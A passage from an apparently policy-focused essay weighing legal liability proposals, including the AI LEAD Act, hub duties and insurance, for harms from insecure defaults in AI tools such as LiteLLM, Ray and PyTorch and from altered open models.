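| Strict liability, as in Rhode Island's bill | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Model developers, but only for how the model behaves |
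| Negligence judged by custom | LiteLLM's maintainers, if most projects avoid such keys | Ray's developers, more likely after the 2024 reports | Probably nobody | Probably nobody | Maintainers whose defaults are worse than usual |
| Minimum standard using MITRE's list | LiteLLM's maintainers | Ray's developers | PyTorch's maintainers | Nobody | Maintainers of any tool with a listed fault |
| Integrator liability | Nobody, unless the gateway came in a commercial product | The same | The seller of a product that opened the file | A company that sold a product built on the altered model | Integrators |
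| Duties for hubs | Probably nobody | Probably nobody | The hub, if it scanned carelessly | The hub, if it ignored clear warnings | Hubs |
| AI LEAD Act | Uncertain, as the company may be unable to sue | Ray's developers, if Ray counts as AI | PyTorch's maintainers, if PyTorch counts as AI | Possibly the original developer | Developers, including volunteers |
| Procurement and funding | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Government suppliers and funded maintainers |

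Strict liability for AI developers does the least for these victims, though it gets much of the attention in debates about AI. It applies to harm from what a model does, while the first three cases involve the software around the model. It would matter more if an agent made a disastrous mistake and there was no careless person between the developer and the victim.

The minimum standard covers the most accidents and gives the people who control the default a reason to change it. It would also be the harshest on volunteers unless it exempted them. An exemption would leave some victims without compensation, but the standard would still mostly cover the LiteLLM and Ray cases because companies develop both programs.

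If an operator is the claimant, their own carelessness could reduce their compensation. The company that kept "sk-1234", for example, ignored a warning in the setup guide. The Ray customers had no such warning because they never saw the software.

None of the proposals does much about the altered model without holding liable a company that had no part in the fraud. Making the original developer pay would give it a reason to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data or keep the weights private, but no useful reason to change a default, since the fraudster can undo any default in the files.

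### What if the person responsible can't pay or can't be found?

Many open-source contributors use pseudonyms, and few could afford a large damages award. In an attack discovered in 2024, someone using the name "JiaT75" spent more than two years gaining the trust of the sole maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool included in almost all Linux systems, and then added a backdoor. Nobody has publicly identified this person, so a lawsuit against the account would have been useless.

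Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer can be held liable in place of a developer who is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A business that runs a free tool by an unknown author would then have to compensate its customers for the tool's defects, so it would have a reason to choose a tool with a known and solvent maker. That seems fair to the customers, though it could push businesses away from good volunteer projects. Choi's hub duties also address the problem of developers who can't pay or be reached, since the hub has money and could check identities.

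A third proposal relies on insurance. *Software Liability and Insurance* (Woods, 2024) explains that technology companies already buy cover for errors in their products, which can give victims a reliable source of compensation. A summary in Lawfare notes that insurers could also sue on behalf of customers they had already paid. This could work well for defaults, because an insurer with hundreds of claims over the same missing login might hire a lawyer, while one operator with a $2,000 loss won't.

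### Foreign developers

Many of the best open models come from China, where an American judgment is hard to enforce. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States before offering an AI system there. Claimants could serve legal papers on that agent, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop a developer that refused to name one.

A legal agent makes it easier to sue but doesn't guarantee that there is any money to collect. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but admits this may not be feasible. Holding the American deployer liable in the foreign developer's place is more practical for products and hosted services, but it doesn't help when a fraudster runs a Chinese model at home.

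### Would developers stop releasing their work?

Weil replies that strict liability discourages a project only if its risks exceed its expected benefits. That holds if the developer receives the benefits, but the developer of an open model or tool gives most of them away, so full liability could stop a release that was good for society as a whole. Weil would pay for such benefits directly with grants, tax credits or prizes, rather than excuse developers from liability for the harm they cause. This is reasonable in principle, but liability could easily take effect before the funding is available.

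Choi is less worried about losing some contributors. Choi thinks the main problem today is too much poor code and too few skilled maintainers, so a risk of liability might usefully discourage careless amateurs. But that risk could just as easily discourage a tired volunteer who maintains important software. XZ Utils, for example, was an unpaid hobby project, and the attacker exploited its maintainer's exhaustion.

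A little evidence suggests that developers are more likely to threaten to leave than to actually leave. When GitHub and other sites began requiring two-step login, several prominent developers said they would abandon their projects. GitHub later reported that nearly 95% of the contributors it had asked in 2023 complied. But setting up two-step login takes minutes, while a developer who is sued could lose their house, so the comparison gives only limited reassurance that developers would stay if they faced liability.

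### Safe defaults that exist only on paper

A company facing liability might do just enough to protect itself. It could require a login by default, then publish a quick-start guide whose first command turns the login off. It could also ask every new user to tick a box accepting the risk, or add the word "safe" to a setting that offers little protection, which was part of the problem with Keras.

The federal purchasing form is an example of a requirement that is easy to satisfy on paper. Choi describes it as weak and full of exemptions, and reports that contractors have rarely faced consequences for signing similar statements without doing the work. A safe harbour that depends on a company's procedures could likewise protect companies that only complete the paperwork.

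Dempsey's emphasis on the finished product is the best reply. If the test begins with the official installation guide, a command in the guide that switches off the login counts against the maker. The AI LEAD Act would also let people sue over inadequate instructions, and it would make a waiver of their rights unenforceable even if they had ticked a box to accept it. The test also has to include the tool's normal use, because operators work around defaults that interfere with their work.
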